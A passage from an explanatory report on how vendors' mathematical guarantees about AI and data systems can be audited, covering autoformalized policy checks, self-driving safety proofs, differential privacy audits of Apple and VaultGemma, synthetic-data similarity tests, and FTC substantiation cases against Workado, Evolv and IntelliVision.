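The 100 percent comes from 62 test cases, only 18 of which were answers the system should have rejected. A system that wrongly approved 15 percent of such answers would still have a 5 percent chance of rejecting all 18. The team also used some of the tests while correcting the rules, and held back only about a third of the tests.

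Some of the problems were in the policy itself. It offers refunds for delays of at least five hours without making clear whether passengers who took the delayed flight qualify. Logic can't settle this, so the airline has to decide. In *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI systems* (All Things Distributed, 2026), Byron Cook of AWS lists such disagreements about rules among the field's biggest challenges, along with "getting autoformalization right".

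This is the strongest claim the evidence supports: "In a test on 563 answers, using rules that nobody had reviewed, our system wrongly approved 0.6 percent of answers and approved 15 percent of the correct ones. When it approves an answer, the translated parts of that answer follow from the extracted rules."

### Wrong translations that look right

Automated Reasoning checks guard against bad translations by comparing several of them. In An and colleagues' test, requiring agreement among three models cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10. But several models can make the same mistake, as the studies of majority voting showed, and work published in 2026 examines how this happens with translations into logic.

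Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, studied 64 safety rules for cloud computing at AWS. They had a language model translate each rule several times. For 44 rules, all the translations meant the same thing. For the other 20, the researchers tested permitted and forbidden configurations on AWS to find out what each rule allowed. The most common translation was too weak for five of the 20, so it would have let a violation through.

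In another example from the paper, the most common translation of a rule was the wrong one. The rule says that all of a web service's "methods" (the operations it offers) must have logging switched on. The largest group of matching translations, four out of ten, accepted a service with no methods at all, just as "all my yachts are insured" is true of a person who has no yachts. Three others required at least one method, with logging on for every method, which was the intended meaning.

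Acar and Goldweber's method orders the translations from strict to lenient and uses a language model to evaluate the differences between them. It moves to a more lenient translation only if the model classifies everything newly permitted as complying with the original rule. The chosen translations were safe for all 20 rules, though two were stricter than necessary.

They also proved, and checked in Lean, that the method never picks a translation that is too weak. The proof's main assumption is that the language model never wrongly accepts a difference. In a larger set of 152 statements, they found three unsafe choices, so the assumption failed at least three times. They report this prominently and say they may have missed others, because they inspected only the cases an AI judge flagged. The same model both wrote and judged the translations, so it could misread a rule the same way twice.

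Testing a policy by its verdicts can also miss errors. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) collected 950 translations of 197 problems. The solver returned the same verdict for 260 of the translations as for their reference versions, even though the two weren't equivalent. Similarly, if the only test case is an employee with 18 months of service, the test would miss a leave rule that says "more than 12" months instead of "at least 12".

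Singh and colleagues, some of whom work at AWS, trained a model to detect such errors. It scored 0.961 on a measure where random guessing would score 0.5. On a set of disputed cases, however, it scored only 0.679 when judged against a panel of language models' interpretations of the original text. It had learned to detect departures from the reference translation, which may not match what the writer meant.

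Reference translations are often doubtful. *NeuroSTAR* (2026), a study of translating requirements into a logic for describing events over time, removed 48.43 percent of the data in existing benchmarks because of ambiguities and inconsistencies.

A customer can catch many of these errors with little effort by testing cases at the boundaries of the rules. For the leave policy, the customer could ask about employees with 11, 12 and 13 months of service, part-time employees, and people who have just moved from part-time to full-time work. The customer can also have each rule translated several times and compare the translations. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) does this with 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine, using a high temperature setting to bring out alternative readings.

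Vendors could also describe their products more carefully. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026), which uses AI agents to translate programs and their requirements into a language for proofs, warns that the process "should not be construed as end-to-end formal verification" because nobody has formally checked all the translations. The same warning would apply to Automated Reasoning checks.

### A proof about driving

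*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) introduced Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules for self-driving cars, to replace an impossible amount of test driving. Its designers wrote the rules directly as mathematics, so RSS doesn't rely on a language model that could misread them.

They estimate that human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours and argue that society will expect machines to be 1,000 times safer. Testing for one fatality per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles at an average of 30 miles per hour. By the rule of three, it would take 90 billion miles without a death. Changing the planning software would mean starting the test again, whereas a proof about the car's decisions requires none of this driving.

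The simplest rule concerns the distance to the car in front. The car must keep a gap of at least

d = v₁t + ½at² + (v₁ + at)²/(2b) − v₂²/(2B)

Here v₁ is the speed of the self-driving car and v₂ the speed of the car in front. The self-driving car takes a time t to respond, may accelerate at up to a in the meantime, and then brakes at b or more. The car in front brakes at B or less. The first two terms add up to the farthest the self-driving car can travel before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the shortest distance in which the car in front can stop. If the gap is at least d, the self-driving car stops in time, whatever the car in front does within its limits.

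Suppose both cars travel at 30 meters per second (67 miles per hour), with t = 1 second, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 meters per second squared. These values are only for illustration. The required gap is

30 + 1 + 128 − 56 = 103 meters

The proof is correct, but a car that keeps exactly this gap can still crash if an assumption fails:

| What really happens | Gap the car would have needed |
|---|---|
| Every assumption holds | 103 m |
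| The car in front brakes at 10 instead of 8 | 114 m |
| The sensors read the front car's speed as 30 m/s when it is 25 | 120 m |
| The road is wet and the self-driving car can brake only at 3 | 145 m |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues state these limits. Their proof covers planning, meaning the car's decisions, and assumes that the hardware and software work without error. They handle sensing separately, with statistics and the redundant sensors discussed earlier. They also explain that no car can be absolutely safe. For example, a car boxed in by traffic can't escape if another car swerves into it.

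The specification is therefore that the car never causes an accident, which is weaker than never having one. The car should also make up for "reasonable" mistakes by other drivers. The promise, carefully worded in the abstract of a 2018 talk at the DATE engineering conference, is that the car "will never cause an accident due to Planning".

Press coverage lost some of this precision. Engadget's *Intel proposes a mathematical formula for self-driving car safety* (2017) described a safe state as one with no risk that the car will cause an accident, "even if other vehicles take unpredictable or reckless actions". This can be literally true, because a reckless driver who hits the car causes that accident, but a passenger could easily take it to mean that reckless drivers are no danger.

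Mobileye lists four more rules on its website. The car must not cut in recklessly, must give way even to drivers who wrongly take the right of way, must be careful where it can't see well, and must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another. The rule about giving way goes beyond what the law requires of drivers in many situations, so the model isn't just a way of shifting blame to others.

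The proof also assumes a safe starting point. When another driver cuts in front of a self-driving car, the gap may suddenly be too small. The car then brakes until the gap is large enough again, but in the meantime nothing guarantees that it can stop in time. In their survey of computer-controlled physical systems, Li and colleagues found that safety was the most common guarantee but often held only from certain starting conditions.

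An auditor should ask for the values of t, a, b and B. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues left such values to discussions with regulators, because the mathematics doesn't determine them. Lowering B shortens the gap and smooths traffic without making the theorem false, but more real cars will be able to brake harder than B. Two companies could therefore both truthfully advertise RSS while their cars carry very different risks.

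### Can anyone prove that an AI is safe in the physical world?

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues proposed extending this kind of proof to AI systems in general. In their approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. They argue that tests can't give enough assurance for very capable or autonomous systems, because tests cover only the situations someone tried.

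Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, that a proof is about symbols and cannot establish that those symbols match the physical world. The AI threats that worry people most involve things like human bodies and whole societies, which are too complex to model in enough detail and whose starting state nobody could measure precisely enough. Dickson therefore expects, at best, guarantees about rough approximations of the world over short periods.

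Nora Ammann, one of the researchers behind the proposal, accepts in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that a proof can't give certainty about the real world, but answers that the proposal never depended on such certainty. Ammann says the guarantee is relative to the world model, which can include its own uncertainty and needs only enough detail for the task.

Both sides agree that such a guarantee depends on its assumptions, but they disagree about whether anyone can build good enough world models for the systems that matter most. The driving example supports Ammann up to a point. The designers of a self-driving car don't need to predict what the driver in front will do, because they can assume harder braking than any real car can manage. This assumption takes up some extra road space but keeps the rest of the proof simple.

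In other cases, caution makes a product much less useful. Suppose a company wants to prove that its DNA synthesis machine will never make anything dangerous. The world model would have to predict what each sequence does in a human body, which biologists often can't do. The company could have the machine refuse every sequence that nobody has studied, but many of its customers are researchers who want exactly those sequences. Dickson's objection is strong here, because a model simple enough to prove things about would either miss real dangers or make the machine useless for much of its work.

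Company policies are the easiest case for formal verification. An employer decides who gets parental leave, so a formal rule about it can be exactly true rather than an approximation. A vendor that offers formal verification for an HR chatbot has to get the translation into formal logic right, and the customer can check that with a few well-chosen questions. For a robot or a laboratory, the vendor also has to show how it tested its model of the physical world and what the system does in conditions the model left out.

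## How are privacy guarantees audited, and can the method be copied?

Buyers can find official guidance on judging mathematical guarantees of privacy. On 6 March 2025, NIST announced the final version of Special Publication 800-226, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). Differential privacy limits how much one record can change a system's output. NIST's example of a claim to evaluate is a software vendor's guarantee that it will be impossible to re-identify anyone in a database.

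Suppose D₁ and D₂ are two versions of a database that differ only in one person's data, and M is a program that adds randomness to what it publishes. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S]

Here e is about 2.718, and a smaller epsilon (ε) means more privacy. Someone who sees the output and wonders whether your record was in the database can change their odds by a factor of at most e^ε:

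| Epsilon | Largest change in the odds | A 50% suspicion can rise to at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 88% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.97% |

A university's survey on cheating shows how a program can meet the definition. Each student enters on a phone whether they have ever cheated on an exam, and the phone sends the true answer with probability 73.1 percent and the opposite with probability 26.9 percent. A cheater's phone is 0.731/0.269 ≈ 2.7 times as likely to send "yes" as an honest student's, so epsilon is 1. A "yes" doesn't prove that the student has cheated, but the university can still estimate how many students have. If 10 percent have cheated, about 31.5 percent of the phones will send "yes", and the university can work backward from that figure.

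The guarantee compares a database that includes you with one that doesn't, so it can't stop someone from learning about you from other people's data. If a study finds that most people in your job drink heavily, an insurer can draw conclusions about you even if you refused to take part.

### What NIST tells evaluators to ask

In the public draft of the guide, Near and Darais (2023) set out what an evaluator has to check. NIST says that later changes made the draft's language more precise. Near and Darais consider an epsilon of 1 or less strong protection in most cases. Many real systems use values between 1 and 20, and experiments have shown that the higher values don't always protect people. The theorem rules out very little when epsilon is high, though a high epsilon doesn't prove that a system leaks.

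Many guarantees include a second number, delta (δ), which the definition adds to the right-hand side of the inequality. Delta leaves room for rare but complete failures. For example, a program that publishes the full record of one random person out of 10,000 satisfies the definition if delta is 1 in 10,000, so delta should be far smaller than that. A vendor can also report a lower epsilon by choosing a larger delta. In an example from Near and Darais, the same guarantee has an epsilon of 1.45 when delta is 1 in 100 and 4.39 when delta is 10⁻²⁰. *(ε, δ) Considered Harmful* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) argues that current reporting can mislead for machine learning, and recommends reporting guarantees as Gaussian differential privacy instead.

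Near and Darais write that the unit of privacy, meaning the difference allowed between the two databases, is in many ways more important than epsilon. Suppose a taxi company gives each trip strong protection, with an epsilon of 0.1. A commuter who takes 400 trips a year has a total epsilon of up to 40, so the data could still reveal where the commuter lives and works. The safest unit is everything that one person contributes.

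Epsilons also add up when a company analyzes the same data repeatedly. Ten analyses at 0.1 each total at most 1, while a weekly report at 1 could reach 52 in a year. An evaluator should ask for the total and the period it covers. A system with a fixed total, or "privacy budget", has to refuse new questions once it reaches that total, which customers may not expect.

Finally, the software has to do what the proof assumes. Near and Darais warn that a query may run slowly or cause an error only when a certain person is in the database, which reveals that the person is there. They strongly recommend well-tested libraries over custom code. An evaluator also has to know who sees the raw data. In the central model, a company collects everyone's true data and adds noise only to the results, so the guarantee gives no protection against a hacker who steals the raw data. In the local model, each person's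 device adds noise before sending anything, as in the survey.

### Apple's daily allowance

Apple announced in June 2016 that it would collect some data under the local model, but it didn't publish its epsilon. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, worked it out from the shipped software. They read its configuration files, which any Mac user could open, and then changed the settings and watched the running code to confirm what each one did. For the four uses that Apple had first announced, the files allowed:

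| Type of data | Epsilon per item | Items per day | Epsilon per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Emoji | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Links into apps | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Search hints | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 16 |

An epsilon of 1 or 2 per item is within the usual range in research, but the system renewed the allowance every day and carried over any unused amount. After 30 days, the permitted total epsilon was 480. Tang and colleagues add that links into apps didn't seem to work on Macs yet, so the real daily maximum on Macs was 6. The daily maximum was 14 on iPhones with a slightly older configuration, which allowed only one new word a day.

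According to Tang and colleagues, Apple's only public comments on its privacy budget were that it limited the number of submissions in a period, attached no identifiers and periodically deleted data from its server. These measures are a serious point in Apple's favor, because a total of 480 is much harder to exploit for someone who can't tell which reports came from the same phone. Tang and colleagues call for research into how much this helps. But users then have to trust Apple's handling of the reports, and the main attraction of the local model is that it should remove the need for that trust.

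Tang and colleagues praised Apple for using differential privacy at all and for safeguards such as a built-in maximum privacy loss of 2 per item. Their main complaint was secrecy, because Apple could raise the permitted loss in an update without telling anyone. A test version of iOS 11 allowed a daily loss at least 29 higher than the versions they had studied.

### A language model with an epsilon of 2

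Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters, with differential privacy from the start. The paper *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) states an epsilon of at most 2.0 and a delta of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. At each training step, the software calculates how each piece of text would change the model, shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed limit, adds the changes together and then adds noise.

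The unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), or very roughly 750 words of English. Google's software cut long documents into several sequences, and it could include the same document up to seven times, though for most sources it was fewer than three. Sinha and colleagues say openly that repeated sequences count as separate units. Simple addition gives the following limits (delta grows too):

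| Text in the training data | Limit on epsilon |
|---|---|
| A letter that appears once, within one sequence | 2 |
| A report of 5,000 tokens, cut into five sequences | 10 |
| A letter that appears seven times | 14 |
| A phone number that appears in 100 sequences | 200 |

An epsilon of 14 allows the odds to change by a factor of 1.2 million, so the theorem offers almost no protection for the last two rows. Sinha and colleagues therefore overstate the guarantee when they write in their introduction that the model learns "without being overly influenced by any single document or user's data". The guarantee covers neither documents nor users, and it leaves out the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, which Google built without differential privacy.

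The stated delta is large for a dataset of this size. If Google packed all 13 trillion tokens into sequences of 1,024, it had about 13 billion sequences, and one divided by 13 billion is slightly less than delta. A program that published one random sequence in full would therefore meet the same definition. Google's method adds noise at every step and shouldn't expose a whole sequence this way, but a reader can't tell that from epsilon and delta alone.

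Tests suggest the model protects text much better in practice than these worst cases imply. Sinha and colleagues took about a million samples of training text, gave the model 50 tokens from each and checked whether it continued with the next 50. It never did, even approximately, whereas every earlier Gemma model they tested had memorized some text. By the rule of three, the rate at which the model reproduces text in this kind of test is probably below 3 in a million.

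The protection greatly reduced the model's quality. VaultGemma scored 11 percent on a set of trivia questions, compared with 40 percent for a Google model of the same size trained without differential privacy. Sinha and colleagues compare VaultGemma's usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

### How an audit can catch a false epsilon

A proof gives an upper limit on epsilon. An auditor can get a lower limit by attacking the system, and if the lower limit is above the advertised epsilon, the advertisement is wrong. The classic method has five steps:

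1. Pick a record that should be easy to detect, such as a picture with the wrong label.
2. Train many models on the data without this record, and equally many on the data with it.
3. Fix a rule for guessing which kind a model is. For example, guess that the record was there if the model gives the wrong label unusually readily. Choose the rule on separate models, then discard those.
4. Count how often the rule says "there" when the record was there (the true positive rate, TPR) and when it wasn't (the false positive rate, FPR).
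5. Calculate the lower limit, with both rates adjusted cautiously for sampling error.

The formula follows directly from the definition. "The rule says 'there'" is one of the sets of outputs that the inequality covers, so TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ. Rearranging gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

In *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues used this method on published code for a new way of training image classifiers. Its developers, Stevens and colleagues, claimed an epsilon of 0.21 and a delta of 1 in 100,000, with 98.9 percent accuracy at recognizing handwritten digits. The claimed epsilon was about 30 times better than the previous state of the art, and an improvement that large is a good reason to check the claim.

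Tramèr and colleagues added one mislabeled digit to the 60,000 training images and trained 100,000 models with it and 100,000 without. Their rule said "there" for 4,922 of the models trained with the digit and 174 of the others. An epsilon of 0.21 allows a ratio of only about 1.2, or roughly 216 hits for 174 false alarms. After a very cautious allowance for chance, the rates were at least 4.491 percent and at most 0.274 percent, so

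ε ≥ ln((0.04491 − 0.00001) / 0.00274) ≈ 2.8

or 13 times the claimed value. The cause was a mistake in the code, which divided by the number of images in a batch once too often. With batches of 4,096 images, the noise was 4,096 times too weak. The developers acknowledged the error and set about fixing it, although the correct amount of noise made the classifier much less accurate.

Two of those developers, Near and Darais, went on to write the NIST guide, so even leading experts can get this wrong. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two similar mistakes in other software. They also credit the developers for releasing their code, since the audit would have been much harder without it. The mathematics of the method wasn't at fault, so a reviewer who checked only the proof would have missed the problem.

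The full experiment ran on eight graphics processors for 50 hours, but Tramèr and colleagues say that training 1,000 models, which takes about eight hours on one processor, would have been enough to refute the claim with 99 percent confidence. That is feasible for a digit classifier, but nobody will train a large language model 1,000 times for an audit.

*Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023) describes an audit that requires training only one model. The auditor prepares many known records, flips a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data, trains the model and guesses which records went in. When delta is zero, each guess has at most an e^ε/(1 + e^ε) probability of being right, which is 73 percent at an epsilon of 1. If the auditor gets 900 out of 1,000 guesses right, epsilon is at least about 2.0, with 95 percent confidence.

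The method that needs less computing is also weaker. Even 1,000 right guesses out of 1,000 show only that epsilon is at least 5.8, so an audit of that size cannot refute a claimed epsilon of 8. Refuting that claim would take about 9,000 guesses, all of them right. For some algorithms, adding more records may not close the gap between the lower limit and the true epsilon, a problem that *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) examines.

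Most auditing tools examine only a program's inputs and outputs, which works poorly when the program is a long chain of different parts. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) proposes a "privacy debugger" that also uses some knowledge of the program's inner workings, so that developers can test their code as they write it.

All of these audits can refute a claim but can't confirm one. If the mislabeled digit had gone undetected, another record or a better guessing rule might still have exposed the mistake.

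### Synthetic data that passes a similarity test

Some companies sell software that turns a sensitive database into synthetic data, or invented records with similar statistics. A hospital might give researchers synthetic patient records instead of real ones. If the software learns those statistics with differential privacy, the guarantee covers the invented records too. Many vendors instead check whether the invented records are too similar to the real ones.

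In a typical test, the vendor sets aside some real records and trains the software on the rest. The vendor then measures the distance from each synthetic record to the nearest training record, and does the same for each record that was set aside. The data passes if the 5th percentile of the distances is no smaller for the synthetic records than for the set-aside ones. About 5 percent of the synthetic records can therefore be arbitrarily close to training records without causing a failure. For example, the data can pass even if 40 out of 1,000 synthetic patients are near-copies of real people with rare diseases.

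*The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics* (Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2023) examined the public claims of 12 vendors. Eleven claimed to comply with privacy regulations, although no standard connects similarity tests to those laws. Five didn't support differential privacy. *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) reports that half the vendors rely only on similarity tests. That figure probably comes from an earlier count, since one vendor, Mostly AI, added differential privacy in November 2024. The 2026 paper also reports that the European Commission used similarity tests on synthetic records of cancer patients.

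The tests can themselves leak data, because they compare synthetic records with real ones and report exact scores. An attacker can submit a dataset, then resubmit it with one guessed record added. If the number of identical matches goes up, the guess is a real person's record. With a more elaborate attack, Ganev and De Cristofaro recovered 78 to 100 percent of the most unusual records in five datasets. Differential privacy in the generating software didn't prevent this, because it didn't cover the scores.

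The attacker needs access to both the generating software and the test scores, so a researcher who has only a single synthetic file can't carry out the attack. Ganev works for SAS, which has a commercial interest in the subject because it bought Hazy, one of the 12 vendors. But the attack is public, so vendors that doubt it can try it themselves. Vendors have a reason to show the scores, since customers want evidence. They could add noise to the scores, but every new dataset would then use up some of the privacy budget, and unlimited data is one of their main selling points.

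Similarity tests are still useful for catching software that copies its training data, and failing one is a good reason to withhold a dataset. Passing is only weak evidence that the dataset is anonymous.

### What other guarantees could borrow

Differential privacy has a public definition that no vendor controls. Tramèr and colleagues could refute a claimed epsilon of 0.21 because epsilon already had an agreed meaning. Pieces Technologies had to devise its own system for deciding which hallucinations were severe. Hospitals and vendors could agree on a shared system, which would make any company's error rate much easier to check.

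The definition also makes it clear which numbers a company has to disclose, but Dibia, Lu and colleagues (2026) write in *We Need a Standard* that the guarantees of real deployments often aren't fully disclosed. They propose a standard privacy label. Near and Darais want certification as well, because most people can't judge an epsilon themselves. A label would work just as well for other guarantees. For example, it could give a certified radius with its distance measure, or an error rate with its denominator and sample size.

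Planting known cases is probably the most useful idea to copy, because the auditor already knows the right answers and nobody has to grade the cases. A company that buys a checker for its chatbot's answers can slip in 200 answers it knows are wrong and count how many the checker approves. A hospital can put invented errors in practice summaries and count how many its doctors catch. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or the count will be a poor guide to how many errors are caught in daily use.

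A privacy audit doesn't need typical test cases, because differential privacy covers every possible record. Even a mislabeled digit is a fair test. Most error rates, however, are averages over typical cases, so a vendor can reasonably object that an auditor's cases were unusual. The makers of legal research tools could raise that objection to some of the questions used to test their products.

Differential privacy also depends much less on outside conditions than the other guarantees do. The vendor generates the noise itself, and the theorem then holds for any data, even against an attacker who knows every other record. Randomized smoothing shares part of this advantage, but conformal prediction requires new questions to resemble old ones, and majority voting requires models that don't make the same mistakes. A vendor can't ensure either condition just by writing correct code. An audit of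 an error rate can therefore become outdated as soon as customers ask different questions, whereas an audit of a privacy program stays relevant until someone changes the program or its settings.

The definition is the hardest part to copy. Until 2006, researchers had no definition of privacy that was both precise enough to use in proofs and close to what people care about. Nobody has found an equally good definition of a "harmless" or "truthful" chatbot, so a vendor that advertises a proof of either has had to choose its own.

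## What evidence does US law require behind such a claim?

US advertising law has no special rule for theorems, so a vendor that advertises one must comply with the general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices in Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act. Broadly, an advertisement is deceptive if it would probably mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their decision to buy. The FTC enforces Section 5, and its policy on substantiation sets out what evidence an advertiser must have before making an objective claim.

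FTC (1984) explains the reasoning in a policy statement that its commissioners still cite. Customers assume that a company has a reasonable basis for its objective claims, and they would rely on a claim less if they knew the company had none. A company without such a basis therefore breaks the law as soon as it publishes the claim, even if the claim later turns out to be true.

Under Section 5, the vendor should have checked its assumptions before publishing the claim, so the FTC can win by showing that the vendor's evidence was inadequate. This makes the FTC's task easier than that of an outside auditor, who can only mark an unchecked assumption "unknown".

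In guidance for sellers of facial recognition, FTC (2024) warns that "Testing after the fact isn't enough." According to the 1984 statement, the FTC will still often decline to file a complaint if new tests prove the claim true, and it may use those tests to interpret older evidence or to write a narrower order. But the FTC has discretion over these decisions, and the new tests don't make the original advertisement lawful.

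The amount of evidence required depends first on the claim's wording. If an advertisement says it has a certain kind of evidence, as in "tests prove," the company needs at least that evidence. Otherwise the FTC weighs the type of claim, the product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of the evidence, and what experts consider reasonable. A company that sorts marketing emails would therefore need less evidence than one that summarizes hospital records. The hospital vendor could argue that grading 300,000 summaries costs too much, but the FTC could answer that the vendor didn't have to advertise a rate it couldn't afford to test.

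### What "mathematically guaranteed" commits a vendor to

"Mathematically guaranteed" resembles "tests prove" because it implies that the claim has a specific kind of support. If the FTC reads it that way, the vendor can't defend weaker evidence by arguing that the implied support would cost too much. By the day the claim appears, the vendor needs a correct proof of the advertised property and evidence that the product meets the proof's assumptions.

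The hypothetical jailbreak filter from the second section would fail this test, because its theorem didn't cover the advertised property and the vendor had collected too few attacks. Collecting more attacks after a complaint wouldn't give the vendor a reasonable basis for the original claim.

Evidence for the assumptions should come from the conditions in which customers use the product. Bedoya (2023), then an FTC commissioner, argued that a company advertising the real-world accuracy of facial recognition needs proof from real life, not only from a lab where every camera is high definition and every photo is perfect. The same applies to a guarantee that uses conformal prediction, because it assumes that the calibration data and the data from customers' use are exchangeable.

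Vendors are also responsible for ambiguity in their claims. In December 2024 the FTC accused IntelliVision, a maker of facial recognition software, of falsely claiming "zero gender or racial bias". Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, wrote that people disagree about what "bias" means and that the FTC was not choosing a definition. Because IntelliVision hadn't chosen one either, it had to substantiate every reasonable interpretation, including equal error rates across groups, which its software didn't have.

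Ferguson was writing only for himself, but he has since become the commission's chairman. His reasoning would be awkward for a vendor that advertises an AI as "mathematically guaranteed safe" without defining "safe", because reasonable customers could take the word in several ways and a theorem proves only what its specification states.

The required standard of evidence is less clear. BBB National Programs, a nonprofit that runs the advertising industry's self-regulation system, says in *Substantiating Advertising Claims in Three Steps* that health and safety claims need more support than others, in the form of competent and reliable scientific evidence. That plainly covers a claim about car crashes, but it's harder to say whether it covers a claim that a chatbot is "safe" in the sense that it doesn't insult anyone. The law firm Crowell & Moring writes in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI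 Detection Claims* (2025) that the standards for AI performance claims are still developing and will probably require information about how the company trained and tested its model.

### When is a claim only puffery?

Companies don't have to substantiate puffery, which is praise too vague for a court to treat as a factual claim. ANA (2024), the Association of National Advertisers, describes it as obvious exaggeration and other claims that nobody can measure, and warns that the same words may be puffery in one context and not in another. These invented phrases show roughly where the line falls:

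| Phrase | Probable treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "AI you'll love working with" | Puffery | Nobody can measure it |
| "Our safest model yet" | Depends on context | The vendor could compare its models on a safety test, but some readers will hear only enthusiasm |
| "Virtually error-free" | Objective | Customers will expect a very low error rate |
| "Mathematically guaranteed 99.9% accurate" | Objective | It gives a rate and says that a proof supports it |

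A vendor might cite a 2025 decision in which a federal court in California dismissed an AI washing suit. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Not Just Copyright Litigation* (2025), investors accused a software company of exaggerating its AI products and so inflating its share price. The court held that the company's statements were either puffery or predictions that came with adequate warnings. It found "we feel good about our ability to compete" too vague to give anyone a particular impression of the company's AI.

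The decision offers little protection to a company that claims a figure like 99.9 percent. Some of the disputed statements were specific, such as one that the company already had 14 AI features, but the investors never identified a feature that fell short of its description. They also had to show that the company knew its statements were false or misleading, and the court found that they hadn't. The FTC's substantiation rule doesn't require such knowledge, and an engineer who sincerely believes a guarantee may still lack a reasonable basis for it.

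### Three cases about technical performance

The FTC's cases against Workado, Evolv and IntelliVision involved the claims most similar to those in the earlier sections. All three cases settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

| Company and product | Advertised | Alleged by the FTC | Main terms of the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workado, AI text detector | "98 percent" accuracy | 53 percent accuracy on general content | No claims about effectiveness without competent and reliable evidence; notice to customers |
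| Evolv, weapon scanners | Detects all weapons and ignores harmless items | Missed weapons, with false alarms of up to 50 percent at higher sensitivity | No performance claims without such evidence; some schools may cancel their contracts |
| IntelliVision, facial recognition | "Zero gender or racial bias" and training on millions of faces | Unequal error rates and training on about 100,000 people | No claims about accuracy or bias without competent and reliable testing |

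None of the orders required a payment. A company that later violates a final FTC order can face a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC's 28 April 2025 announcement of the Workado case.

#### Workado

Workado's tool estimates whether a person or an AI wrote a text. The company said it had developed the tool with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the tool's model was trained to classify only academic writing, while customers mostly submitted marketing content.

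The 53 percent figure is also ambiguous. In its press release, the FTC describes it as accuracy on general-purpose content and says the product "did no better than a coin toss", but the analysis describes it as accuracy on AI-generated text. If the test contained no human writing, 53 percent is the share of AI texts that the tool caught. The comparison with a coin toss could then be unfair, because a tool that catches 53 percent of AI texts and almost never mislabels human writing would be far better than a coin. On either reading, the result is far below 98 percent.

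Workado could have discovered the problem by testing its tool on 20 blog posts. A tool with 53 percent accuracy would get about nine of them wrong. If its true accuracy were 98 percent and its errors were independent, it would get nine or more wrong less than once in 10 billion such tests.

The proposed order also required Workado to describe its evidence on its website within a day of making a new claim about a product's effectiveness. This would save an outside auditor a lot of work. The FTC made the order final in August 2025 by a 3-0 vote.

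#### Evolv

In its press release of 26 November 2024, the FTC cites a case from October 2022 in which an Evolv scanner missed a seven-inch knife at a school. Someone then used the knife to stab a student. School officials raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate rose to 50 percent, meaning about half of unarmed students would set it off.

The alleged deception therefore resembles the jailbreak filter's omission. Scanner settings that stopped fewer harmless people let more weapons through, but Evolv advertised good results on both counts. Sports Litigation Alert's *FTC Settlement with Stadium Security Company Evolv Technologies* reports that in a 2021 test at a soccer stadium, the scanners detected knives only 58 percent of the time and missed two small handguns. When Evolv introduced another setting in 2023, it was more open with customers, telling them that some knives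 would still get through and that they might need more staff.

Evolv had also advertised a report by a sports security center as validation by a "fully independent third party". According to Ferguson's (2024) statement on the case, the FTC alleged that Evolv helped design the experiment, worked with the center to remove negative findings and sponsored lunches at its conferences. An auditor who receives an outside test report should therefore ask who designed the test and whether a longer version exists.

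The court entered the order on 5 December 2024, and Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), defines competent and reliable evidence. Qualified people must have produced and evaluated it objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. The definition includes "analyses" as well as tests, so a mathematical proof could presumably be part of the evidence, alongside tests or records that support its assumptions.

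#### IntelliVision

IntelliVision claimed to have trained its software on millions of faces. The FTC alleged that it had used images of about 100,000 people and then generated variants of those images. Counting the variants as separate faces inflates the sample size, much as counting 14 hospital summaries of one patient as 14 independent cases would. According to Ferguson, the company also claimed one of the highest accuracy rates in the world, although its software was not among the top hundred in NIST's tests.

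IntelliVision also claimed that no photo or video could fool its software. The FTC alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for such a categorical claim, but not that anyone had fooled the software. The same objection would apply to a vendor that advertises a chatbot as certified against all jailbreaks.

Under the order described in the FTC's *IntelliVision Technologies Corp.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024), the company must document the method and date of each test, the source and number of the images, the number of different people in them, and any changes it made to the images. It must also keep any information that "calls into question or contradicts the results". The FTC made the order final in January 2025 by a vote of 5-0. A buyer could ask any AI vendor for the same records.

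### What changed under the current FTC

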